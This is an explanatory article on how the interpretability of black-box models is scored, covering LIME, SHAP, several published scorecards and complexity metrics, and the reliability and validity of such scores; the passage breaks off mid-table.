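# Scoring the interpretability of black-box models: aggregate metrics and their validity

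## What is scored when a model is called interpretable

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain, or to present in understandable terms, to a human. Developers, reviewers and regulators sometimes want something shorter than a description, so they rate models. They may use a scorecard, which is a fixed list of criteria, or an aggregate score, which is one number that combines several ratings or measurements.

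Suppose a lender is choosing between two black-box credit models that predict repayment about equally well. The vendors rate one 0.8 for interpretability and the other 0.6. The 0.8 might be the share of applicants for whom a simple imitation of the model gives the same decision, the fraction of boxes ticked on a questionnaire, or the proportion of loan officers who could guess the model's decision after reading an explanation. It might also be an average of all three, with weights that somebody chose. Published scores differ in what they measure, so the lender can't interpret the 0.2 gap without knowing what was scored.

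Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that the term covered several distinct ideas. He asked that any such claim specify a definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

### Black-box models, white-box models and surrogates

A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because of secrecy. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe it in *Measurement and Fairness* as a regression model, a fairly ordinary kind of statistical formula, whose full details are not readily available. A large neural network can be too complex to follow even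 when all its parameters are available.

A white-box model is one whose workings a person can read directly. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives the example of a decision tree of depth 3, which reaches its answer after at most three questions. Such models are not new in lending. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. Lipton notes that the company cited interpretability as a reason.

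Explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, which a compliance team looking for bias would want. A local explanation describes why the model gave one output, such as a loan refusal.

One way to explain a black-box model is to train a surrogate, a white-box model that imitates its outputs. The lender could run ten thousand old applications through the black-box model, record the decisions, and train a small tree on those decisions instead of on who repaid. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, distinguishes fidelity from predictive accuracy, since a surrogate that copies a bad model well has high fidelity but predicts badly.

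Fidelity also differs from faithfulness, which is how far an explanation names what in fact drives the output. If the black-box model relies on postcode and the surrogate relies on income, and the two move together, the outputs may match almost perfectly while the surrogate gives the wrong reason. Researchers do not keep the two words apart with any consistency. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, concede that their own reporting template cannot settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper corresponds to "fidelity" in another. (XAI is the usual abbreviation for explainable AI.)

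### LIME and SHAP

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is one of two local explanation methods that appear often in the scoring literature. It builds a surrogate around a single input. It breaks the input into pieces that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text, makes many copies with some pieces missing, and runs the black-box model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, limiting how many pieces may carry a weight. If *f* is the black-box model and *g* the simple one, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). L is the sum of squared differences between *f* and *g* over the copies, weighted by each copy's closeness to the original, π, and Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability", since it keeps the explanation short but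 does not measure whether anyone understands it. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. They also acknowledge that if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum may be faithful to it.

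SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the difference between a prediction and a base value among the features. The base value is the average prediction when nothing about the applicant is known. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, contains a credit case in which the base value for "good credit" is 0.7 and the applicant's value is 0.32, so the features have to account for a drop of 0.38. In an invented breakdown of this drop, only debt and late payments matter. Knowing the debt alone lowers the prediction to 0.5, knowing the late payments alone lowers it to 0.6, and knowing both lowers it to 0.32. If debt comes first, it accounts for 0.20 of the drop and late payments account for 0.18. If late payments come first, they account for 0.10 and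 debt accounts for 0.28. SHAP averages over the two orderings, which gives 0.24 to debt and 0.14 to late payments, for a total of 0.38.

This averaging comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given way of representing missing features, only one additive division meets three conditions: the shares sum to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. The proof covers the arithmetic of the division, not whether a loan officer can use the result. Each added feature doubles the number of feature combinations, so in practice software approximates the values, often by assuming that features are independent, which income and debt rarely are.

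### Transparency, and explanations added afterwards

LIME and SHAP explain a black-box model without changing it. Lipton calls such explanations post-hoc and distinguishes them from transparency, which means that a person understands how the model itself works. He identifies three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for all patients above a certain blood pressure. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, which provably converges on a unique solution for linear models. When Lipton wrote, there was no such proof for deep neural networks.

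A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent but not simulatable, and Lipton suggests that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Readable parts can also mislead, since the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. A model's family therefore does not determine how interpretable it is, and a score that rates all linear models highly does not measure their interpretability.

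The meanings of terms also vary between papers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* sorts models by Lipton's three senses, but it describes algorithmic transparency as the openness of the mathematical process from input to output, whereas Lipton meant the transparency of the learning algorithm. Two scores for "algorithmic transparency" could therefore rate different things.

Lipton accepts that post-hoc explanations can be useful. People's explanations of their own decisions are often informative, even though nobody can trace the workings of their brains. But he worries that someone who tunes explanations to please an audience may end up, deliberately or not, with ones that are plausible and false. Neither of the lender's models is simulatable, so 0.8 and 0.6 are more likely to be ratings of the explanations that come with the models than of the models themselves.

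### The model, the method or the single explanation

A score can apply to a model, an explanation method, or a single explanation. The depth of a decision tree is a property of the model. The range of models a method can handle, which Molnar's chapter calls portability, is a property of the method. A single explanation can be scored on how closely the reasons given to one refused applicant match the model's behaviour in that case. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of metrics for explanations, makes the same division but then treats methods and explanations together, since most metrics judge a method by the explanations it produces.

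That is sensible when the aim is to compare methods. It helps the refused applicant less, because a method with an average fidelity of 0.8 may be nearly perfect for most people and useless for a few. Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that when an explanation looks odd, say because it gives postcode as the main reason for a refusal, a reader cannot tell whether the model relies on postcode or the method has misrepresented the model. A low score for an odd explanation might therefore penalise a method that accurately describes a flawed model.

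Cards also differ in what they cover. There are no standard categories, but the items can be grouped into functionality, performance and usefulness. Functionality covers which explanations a system offers, what they explain and who can get them. For example, a refused applicant may be able to obtain the reasons for that refusal, or staff may get only a general description of the model. An assessor can usually check this from documents. Performance covers technical quality, including stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the method runs again. One test of stability is whether two applicants whose incomes differ by ten dollars receive much the same reasons. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) covers both functionality and performance, with sections on global and local explanations and a low-or-high entry for whether explanations correspond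 to the system's reasoning.

An explanation is useful if it helps people do something better, for example if loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes with it than without it. Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, distinguishes whether explanations satisfy the people who receive them from whether they are faithful to the model. But satisfaction is a weaker standard than usefulness. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people trusted predictions more readily when an explanation came with them, often without examining the explanation.

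### Testing with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out the real task, such as loan officers deciding on applications with the explanations in front of them. This type of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

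Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task instead of experts doing the real job. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or identify what change to an application would make the model approve it. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A forward-simulation score needs a baseline, because if the lender's model approves 80% of applications, a participant can score 0.8 by always answering "approve", without understanding the model.

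In functionally-grounded evaluation, a researcher computes a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in an explanation, without involving people. (The name is unrelated to functionality in the sense above.) Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once someone had validated the proxy in experiments with people, so the proxy's credibility depends on those experiments.

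Metrics that need no people may seldom be checked against studies with people. Dembinsky and colleagues gathered 362 publications on such metrics and condensed them into 41 groups. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and report that the literature leans heavily towards these metrics, although one survey found that joint human-AI task performance dominated the literature it covered. They warn against drawing conclusions about people from purely technical metrics. They also distinguish a property, such as fidelity or clarity, from the metrics that quantify it, because several metrics for the same property can give conflicting results.

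### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that shows 75 kg every morning for someone who weighs 70 kg is reliable, because its repeated measurements agree, but its readings are wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random error, which scatters the readings and reduces reliability, from systematic error, which reduces validity. Averaging ten readings from the scale would reduce any random error but not the systematic error of 5 kg.

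A constant error may matter little to the lender. If every interpretability score were 0.1 too high, the two models would still rank in the same order. Errors distort the comparison when they differ between the things being compared. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their heights but men do so by more, which skews any comparison between the sexes. A score that rewarded long documentation would similarly favour vendors with more technical writers.

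A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a matter of degree, which calls for several kinds of evidence. One of their examples is a type of model that selects patients for extra medical support, using the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But cost also reflects access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. In one such model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

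Ratings of explanations can be reliable even when their validity is doubtful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, used six questionnaire scales, each meant to measure a different aspect of explanation quality. Answers within each scale were consistent, with Cronbach's alpha, a common index of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, between .71 and .88. But answers overlapped so much between scales that the study's tests could not establish six distinct qualities. The study kept the scales separate on conceptual grounds and called the differences between them provisional. A score that averages six such ratings might therefore reflect one general impression rather than six qualities.

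Criterion validity is the extent to which a score correlates with an outcome that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, divides it into concurrent and predictive forms; the predictive form concerns how a system later performs in use. Jacobs and Wallach place predictive validity under construct validity instead, and disciplines differ on this. For the lender, the outcome could be how many wrongful refusals its officers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that the evidence could take the form of a matrix with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and in each cell how well the method served the task. They acknowledged that it would be expensive, since every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. The lender has scores for only two models, so even a correct ranking would be weak evidence of criterion validity, because a score unrelated to outcomes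 would still rank the better model first half the time.

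## Scorecards filled in by developers and experts

Developers, researchers who compare explanation methods, or outside experts can score a model's interpretability by filling in a form about it. The entries may be descriptions, ticks, ordered levels or ratings, and only some forms give a total.

### Four cards without a total

Gary Klein, Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller wrote the self-explanation scorecard in 2019 for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Research on education has found that people learn by explaining things to themselves, and the card ranks the material that an AI system gives them for doing so. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe its eight levels:

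1. Null: the system offers no explanation.
2. Features: it highlights parts of the input, for instance with a heat map over an image.
3. Successes: it shows examples of its decisions or recommendations.
4. Mechanisms: it comes with a general description of how it works.
5. AI reasoning: it displays decision rules, or the weight it gives to different pieces of information.
6. Failures: it shows examples of its mistakes.
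7. Comparisons: it contrasts cases, for instance through counterfactuals, which describe what it would do if a particular feature were different.
8. Diagnoses of failures: it gives reasons for its mistakes, or lets users provoke mistakes and work out the reasons themselves.

LIME's weighted words belong at level 2, since they highlight features. A list of creditworthy applicants whom the lender's model wrongly refused would be at level 6, and an explanation of why it refused them would be at level 8.

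Mueller and colleagues recommend the card to developers who want to find gaps in a system they are still working on. They suppose that higher levels generally give people more relevant information, but they do not claim that a higher level will work better in any particular case. For example, they cite a 2020 master's thesis in which Alam found that physicians often explained diagnoses by setting out their reasoning, yet written reasoning did not make users of a simulated diagnosis system more satisfied. The levels are also only a ranking. Nobody has measured how far level 6 is above level 3, so a vendor that divided its level by eight and advertised the result as a score would have no basis for the number.

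In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) ask for much more detail. They want every explanation method to come with a fact sheet of 36 items in five groups, and they completed one for LIME as an example. Nine functional items record technical matters, such as which kinds of model the method can explain and how long it takes to run. Ten operational items concern its use, including the intended audience and the background knowledge they need. Eleven usability items describe the explanations from the reader's point of view. Four safety items cover matters such as stability and whether explanations reveal enough for somebody to copy or game the model. The remaining two record how the creators validated the method, through user studies or synthetic experiments.

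Several usability items would matter to a refused applicant. An explanation is actionable if it cites something the applicant can change, such as the number of active loans, rather than something fixed, such as age. Under "chronology", Sokol and Flach describe an applicant with three loans who would qualify after repaying any one of them, and argue that people find it most natural to hear about the most recent loan. The item on soundness conflates faithfulness with fidelity. Sokol and Flach define soundness as truthfulness to the underlying model (faithfulness) but suggest measuring it by comparing the outputs of the model and the explanation (fidelity).

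The entries are descriptions, and some of them conflict, so adding them up would make little sense. For example, an explanation should fit what the reader already believes (coherence) but also contain something surprising (novelty), and simplifying it can reduce its fidelity. Sokol and Flach also recommend stating whether an entry describes the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation, which can lack properties that the theory guarantees.

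*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* is shorter and uses tick boxes and brief written answers, with no numbers. The assessor first works out who needs explanations and why, because an elderly person with a domestic robot needs to know less about its limits than the agency that certifies it. The form then covers access to the source code, training data and developers, and whether there is adequate information on how the system works and how well it performs. For local explanations, the assessor ticks the questions that the system can answer, such as "Why?", "Why not?", "What if?" and "How to be?". The last asks what would have to change for a different outcome, which is probably what a refused applicant cares about most.

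The assessor rates faithfulness, which the form calls veracity, as low or high, and also notes what the developers did to ensure it. One way to check faithfulness is to look for two cases that the system treats differently even though its explanation mentions only what they share. Suppose the credit model refuses one applicant and approves another with the same debt and income. If the explanation for the refusal mentions only debt and income, it must have left out whatever made the difference.

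The paper includes completed forms for six systems, which show details that a total score would have hidden. ChatGPT, used to recommend activities to a traveller, could answer many types of question, but there was no information on any steps taken to make its answers reflect its actual reasons. A service robot's planning system kept a log that could support reliable explanations, but developers had to assemble them by hand. A system that generates medical images had good general documentation, but the only information it could give about an individual image was a confidence level. So far only the form's creators have used it, so it is unclear whether two independent assessors would tick the same boxes.

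Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, designed a card for medical devices with a descriptive part and a quantitative part. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but present the card as a way to start a discussion, not as a regulatory requirement. The descriptive part names the explanation method, its audience and task, its known limitations, and how the developers validated it. The quantitative part has four criteria. Consistency is what other researchers call stability, and fidelity here means faithfulness. Plausibility is the overlap between an explanation and what a human expert would point to. Usefulness is the effect on how well or quickly a medical professional performs the task.

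They tried the card on two methods that produce heat maps, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, applied to a model that detects breast lesions. The test set was 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at an exactly known position. To measure consistency, they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The heat maps changed noticeably even when the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM scored higher on plausibility because its heat maps overlapped more with the lesions. It also scored higher on fidelity, which they tested by disrupting the model or removing the highlighted region. They did not measure usefulness because that requires a study with medical professionals.

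Lago and colleagues recommend assessing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and involving experts only for methods that pass all three, although the card sets no pass marks. This saves the experts' time, but testing plausibility before fidelity can rule out an odd explanation that accurately describes a flawed model. In one of their examples, a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights the background is implausible but faithful, and an assessor who followed the order would reject it before testing its fidelity.

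### Little about usefulness

None of the four cards sorts its items into functionality, performance and usefulness, but doing so makes them easier to compare.

| Card | Functionality | Performance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation scorecard (Mueller and colleagues) | Type of explanatory material, in eight levels | No items | No items |
| Explainability Fact Sheets (Sokol and Flach) | Most functional and operational items, plus interactivity and personalisation | Soundness, completeness, stability, synthetic tests | One item for user studies |
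| *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* | Access, documentation, types of question, automation | Veracity, low or high | No items |
| FDA researchers' card (Lago and colleagues) | Method, audience, task, limitations | Consistency, plausibility, fidelity | One criterion, left unmeasured in the example |

The usefulness column clearly has the least in it. Even the items in Sokol and Flach's usability group mostly describe desirable features of an explanation. An assessor can count the reasons in a loan refusal, and confirm that the applicant could act on them, without asking any applicant whether the explanation helped. Only one of the 36 items, the one for user studies, is devoted to evidence from people, and an assessor can use it to record either a study of which explanation participants find most appealing or a study of their decisions.

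The EU's much shorter Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which organisations use to assess themselves, has only two questions on explanation, according to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*. One is whether the organisation continuously surveys users on whether they understand the system's decisions. Such a survey measures perceived understanding, which can be much higher than actual understanding, but the longer scoresheet has no item on users' understanding.

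The gap likely exists because usefulness takes more effort to measure. A developer can fill in most of the functionality items from documentation in an afternoon and compute consistency on stored data, whereas a usefulness study needs participants, a realistic task and a comparison group. A vendor could therefore complete almost every entry on these cards without showing an explanation to a loan officer.

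### Averaging five ratings

In December 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation for cloud and AI security, published a scorecard that does compute a total. Its author, Novack (2025), in *AI Explainability Scorecard*, works at Aiceberg, where he helps companies build explainability into their AI systems, so his employer has a commercial interest in the subject. The scorecard has five criteria, each rated from 1 to 5:

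- Faithfulness: whether the explanation represents how the model in fact reached its output.
- Comprehensibility: whether non-technical users and experts in the relevant field can understand it.
- Consistency: whether similar inputs receive similar explanations.
- Accessibility: whether people can obtain and use the explanation without much time, expertise or computing power.
- Optimization clarity: whether it helps engineers to debug and improve the system.

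Accessibility belongs under functionality, and faithfulness and consistency belong under performance. The remaining two are closer to usefulness than most items on the other cards, but the ratings do not come from tests with users or engineers. Novack explains each rating in a short phrase and does not say who decided on it or how.

He rated four types of model, and then a large language model (LLM) combined with a surrogate. The last column below shows each mean recalculated with faithfulness and consistency given double weight.

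| Model | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Consistency | Accessibility | Optimization clarity | Mean | Mean with double weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.86 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.43 |
| Transformers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 2.71 |
| LLMs | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.57 |
| LLM with surrogate | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.86 |

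With equal weights, LLMs score higher than transformers, 3.0 to 2.6. If faithfulness and consistency count double, the LLM gets 4 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 18 points and the transformer gets 6 + 2 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 19. Dividing by the total weight of 7 gives 2.57 and 2.71, so the order reverses. If *w* is the weight on those two criteria and the others keep a weight of 1, the LLM has 3*w* + 12 points and the transformer has 6*w* + 7. The two tie when *w* is 5/3, and any larger weight puts the transformer ahead.

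Such weights are realistic. Novack himself writes that a healthcare model should score high on faithfulness and consistency, while a research prototype might put accessibility and optimization clarity first. He advises teams to balance the criteria to suit the context, but his published means weight all five equally. A hospital and a research laboratory could therefore reasonably use the same ratings to rank the two types of model in opposite orders, which is one of several ways weighted sums can mislead.

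A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two rows largely describe the same systems, since most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The ratings differ because Novack considers a different kind of explanation in each row. For transformers, he has in mind technical analysis, such as maps of the model's attention, which is informative for engineers but hard for everyone else to understand. For LLMs, he rates chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary language. He gives it 5 for comprehensibility because it is easy to read, but 2 for faithfulness because the written steps may not match the internal process. The same model could therefore receive 2.6 or 3.0, depending on which kind of explanation the rater looked at.

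The surrogate raises the LLM's average score from 3.0 to 3.8. It is a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new output with stored examples and presents the most similar ones as an explanation. Gains in faithfulness (one point) and optimization clarity (three) are cancelled out by losses in comprehensibility (one) and accessibility (three), so the entire net gain of four points comes from consistency, which rises from 1 to 5. Novack gives the 5 because identical inputs always produce identical neighbours. The lookup would guarantee this even if the neighbours had no connection with the reasons for the LLM's output.

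Novack acknowledges that the surrogate reflects the model's observable behaviour, not its internals. Adding it does not help anyone understand the LLM's internal workings, but the score has risen above the 3.4 that he gives to neural networks in general. The surrogate's fidelity would have to be measured separately, and the scorecard contains no figure for it.

### Two medical scales from 2026

*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* (Yang and Yang, 2026) studies legal disputes over AI-assisted diagnosis of children, with data from a single hospital in China. Its scale runs from 0 to 1 and has five dimensions: how far one can trace the diagnostic logic, how well the system displays the weights of clinical features, whether it describes its decision path in text, whether it gives warnings and confidence scores, and how well the basis for its decisions matches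 paediatric practice. A system that scores 0.85 or more counts as a "white-box model", one between 0.6 and 0.85 as a "gray-box model", and one below 0.6 as a "black-box model".

These labels can mislead, because a neural network that prints a decision path, displays feature weights and reports its confidence could earn many of the points even if nobody can follow its calculations. The scale mostly scores functionality, along with some performance through the match to paediatric practice, and it doesn't test whether doctors make better decisions. Yang and Yang also apply the labels inconsistently. Their methods define a black-box system as one scoring below 0.6, but their results use the label for every system below 0.80. The eight systems in that group average 0.61, which is a grey-box score under the definition in the methods.

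The scale was developed with the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds until they converge. The panel consisted of three paediatricians, four medical engineers and eight specialists in law or forensic medicine. The content validity index, which is usually the share of experts who consider an item relevant, averaged over the items, was 0.89. The experts therefore largely agreed that the items belonged on the scale, but the index does not measure whether systems that score well on them are easier to understand.

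The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for agreement between raters was 0.87. Yang and Yang state that they have not verified the scale's structural validity, which concerns whether the five dimensions fit together as a single score requires. A system might display feature weights very well but match paediatric practice badly, and one number would describe neither. They also have not tested the scale at other institutions, and describe the 0.85 threshold as exploratory.

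Kodipyaka, Suganya and Johnson (2026), in *LungCraft*, present a system that classifies lung tumours in CT scans and explains its output with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map over the scan, and SHAP, which estimates how much measured features such as the tumour's shape and texture contributed. They also introduce an Interpretability Index, on which LungCraft scores 4.6 out of 5. The index averages two reviewers' ratings on five equally weighted criteria: whether the model locates the tumour as a radiologist would expect, whether it indicates which features mattered, whether the format suits clinicians, whether explanations are stable across similar cases, and whether they match recognised signs of disease.

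Two of the criteria correspond closely to LungCraft's two explanation methods, so a system with only one method starts at a disadvantage. Two others reward plausibility, meaning agreement with what radiologists expect. The criterion about which features mattered comes closest to faithfulness, but a reviewer who looks only at the output cannot tell whether the listed features drove the decision. The reviewers judged other researchers' earlier models from published descriptions and pictures, a limitation that Kodipyaka and colleagues acknowledge. Stability must have been especially hard to judge this way.

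The published scores also conflict with the scoring rules. A model without explanations automatically receives 1 on two of the five criteria, so even with the maximum of 5 on the others, it can average only (1 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.4. The three such models in the comparison have scores of 3.5, 3.8 and 3.9. Either the reviewers did not apply the rule or someone miscalculated the averages. Readers therefore cannot reproduce the scores from the method. The error favours LungCraft's competitors, so it does not look like an attempt to flatter LungCraft.

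### What agreement between raters can show

If one consultant gave the lender's first model 0.8 and another gave it 0.4, the score would depend mainly on which consultant the lender had hired. Evidence that raters agree can rule this out. An ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from the raters or chance. A value of 0.87 suggests that raters understood the paediatric scale in much the same way and that replacing one of them would not change the ranking much.

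Agreement also limits how useful a score could be. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.49 would cap the correlation at 0.7, and 0.87 would cap it at about 0.93. These are upper limits, so a scale with a reliability of 0.87 may still have no correlation with how well doctors understand the system.

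Raters can agree because they share the same error. Two people may both be convinced by an LLM's fluent but inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. Two reviewers with the same training may expect the same region of a scan to be highlighted and give high marks whenever it is. A more demanding check than measuring agreement would be to include deliberately falsified explanations and see whether the ratings fall.

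The way researchers set up a rating exercise can also produce agreement. LungCraft's index has an ICC of 0.79 across all the models. If the reviewers followed the rule on default scores, they gave every model without explanations identical ratings on two of the five criteria without using any judgement. Including very different models can also raise the ICC. Raters can easily agree that a system with two kinds of explanation beats one with none, but this does not show that they could reliably separate two similar systems, such as the lender's models scoring 0.8 and 0.6.

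Kodipyaka and colleagues report a second check, in which the two reviewers judged whether heat maps for six cases were clinically relevant. One reviewer accepted all six and the other accepted five, so they agreed on five cases out of six, or 83.3%. But raters who say "relevant" nearly every time will agree often whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

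κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kodipyaka and colleagues used 0.694 for chance agreement and obtained a kappa of 0.45, which they describe as moderate, but their own table of ratings implies a kappa of 0. One reviewer always said "relevant" and the other did so in five cases out of six, so the expected agreement is 1 × 5/6 + 0 × 1/6 = 0.833, which equals the observed agreement. A kappa of 0 doesn't show that the reviewers were guessing, because with six cases and one reviewer who never gave a negative answer, the exercise could not have shown agreement beyond chance. Kodipyaka and colleagues describe the review as exploratory and call for a larger study with more readers.

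Testing whether a score means anything outside the rating exercise requires comparing it with an outcome. Yang and Yang compared interpretability scores with the time taken to settle who was liable in 17 legal disputes. Disputes over the nine systems with high scores took 15.1 days on average, and those over the eight with low scores took 69.2. They warn that the sample is small and that the association is not evidence of cause. The figures are also inconsistent, since the two group averages imply an overall average of about 41 days, but Yang and Yang report 66.8.

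## Scores computed from a model's complexity

A lender can do without raters if a program computes the score from the model itself, usually by measuring its complexity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers often equate complexity with lack of interpretability. They count the rules in a rule list, the levels of a tree, or the non-zero weights in a linear model. Each count suits one kind of model and requires access to its internals, so the lender could not use these counts to compare a tree with a neural network, or to score a vendor's model that it can only query.

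Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, treat a model purely as a function that turns inputs into a prediction, so they can measure its complexity with only some data and the ability to run the model. They argue that a simple function makes plots and other post-hoc explanations shorter and more reliable.

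### Features, interactions and main effects

One can write any function of *p* inputs as a constant, plus a curve for each input, plus a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term that involves all of them:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ) + … + *f*₁…ₚ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ)

According to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), a person can arguably grasp a function of many inputs as a whole only if it consists of low-dimensional parts like the first few terms. The decomposition is not unique without further conditions, because one can move part of a curve into a pair term without changing the total. Molnar and colleagues choose one decomposition using accumulated local effects (ALE). To find the main effect of income, ALE averages how much the prediction changes for people at each income level when their income rises slightly.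 It then adds up these average changes along the income range and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean is zero. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) provides an explicit decomposition for models whose inputs are categories.

The number of features used (NF) is the number of inputs that affect the prediction. For each input, an algorithm samples rows from the data, replaces the input's value with one from another row, and checks whether any prediction changes. Molnar and colleagues tested this on models of Boston house prices whose true NF they knew. Its count was always correct for the linear models. For decision trees, its average error was 0.28 features with samples of 10 rows, 0.02 with 50 rows, and zero with 500. Small samples can miss an input that a tree uses in only one branch. Any change counts, so an input that barely changes the prediction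 adds as much to NF as the most important one.

Interaction strength (IAS) is the share of the variation in predictions that the main effects leave unexplained. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, for instance if extra income helps applicants with large debts more than others. If *f*ₘ is the constant plus all the main effects, then, with sums over the data,

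IAS = Σ(*f*(*x*) − *f*ₘ(*x*))² / Σ(*f*(*x*) − *f*₀)²

A value of 0 means that the separate curves reproduce the model exactly.

Main effect complexity (MEC) measures how many numbers it takes to describe the curves. The program fits straight segments to each curve, adding more until they explain 95% of its variance, and then counts the parameters. A straight line or a single step between two flat stretches counts as 1, and a V shape counts as 3. MEC averages these counts over all the curves, giving more weight to curves that vary more. The 95% threshold is a judgement, since Molnar and colleagues found that anything from 90% to 99% looked like a good approximation.

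### A worked example

Suppose a model has three independent inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and predicts *f* = 2*a* + *ab*. The formula uses only *a* and *b*, so NF is 2.

Raising *a* changes *f* by 2 + *b* per unit. Because *b* averages 0, the average change is 2, so the main effect of *a* is the straight line 2*a*. Raising *b* changes *f* by *a* per unit, which averages 0, so the main effect of *b* is flat. The main effects add up to 2*a* and leave *ab* unexplained. The variance of 2*a* is 4, the variance of *ab* is 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so IAS = 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. MEC is 1 because the only main effect that isn't flat is a straight line.

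When *a* is 3, each extra unit of *b* adds 3 to the prediction, and when *a* is −3, it subtracts 3. Someone who saw only the flat curve for *b* might wrongly conclude that *b* doesn't matter. A high IAS is a sign that the average curves can mislead in this way. In a simulation with 500 data points, Molnar and colleagues trained three models with increasing interaction strength and found that the average curve became a steadily worse guide to individual cases.

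The score depends on the population as well as the model. If the mean of *b* were 3 instead of 0, the main effect of *a* would be 5*a*, with a variance of 25, and IAS would fall to 1/26, or about 0.04. Correlation can also lower the score. If *a* and *b* follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, IAS falls to about 0.02, because the main effects become curved and capture most of the product. Two lenders could get very different scores for the same model if income and debt are more closely related among one lender's customers than among the other's.

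Interaction strength also depends on the units of the model's output. Logistic regression adds effects in log-odds, not probabilities. If an applicant's log-odds of default are −4 and each of two problems adds 2, the probability of default is 2% with neither problem, 12% with one and 50% with both. The problems don't interact in log-odds, but in probabilities the second adds far more than the first. A vendor could therefore lower its model's interaction strength by reporting log-odds instead of probabilities.

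### Scores for real models

Molnar and colleagues computed the measures for seven types of model on four datasets. These are some of their results for predicting the critical temperature of superconductors from 81 inputs:

| Model | Mean squared error | NF | IAS | MEC |
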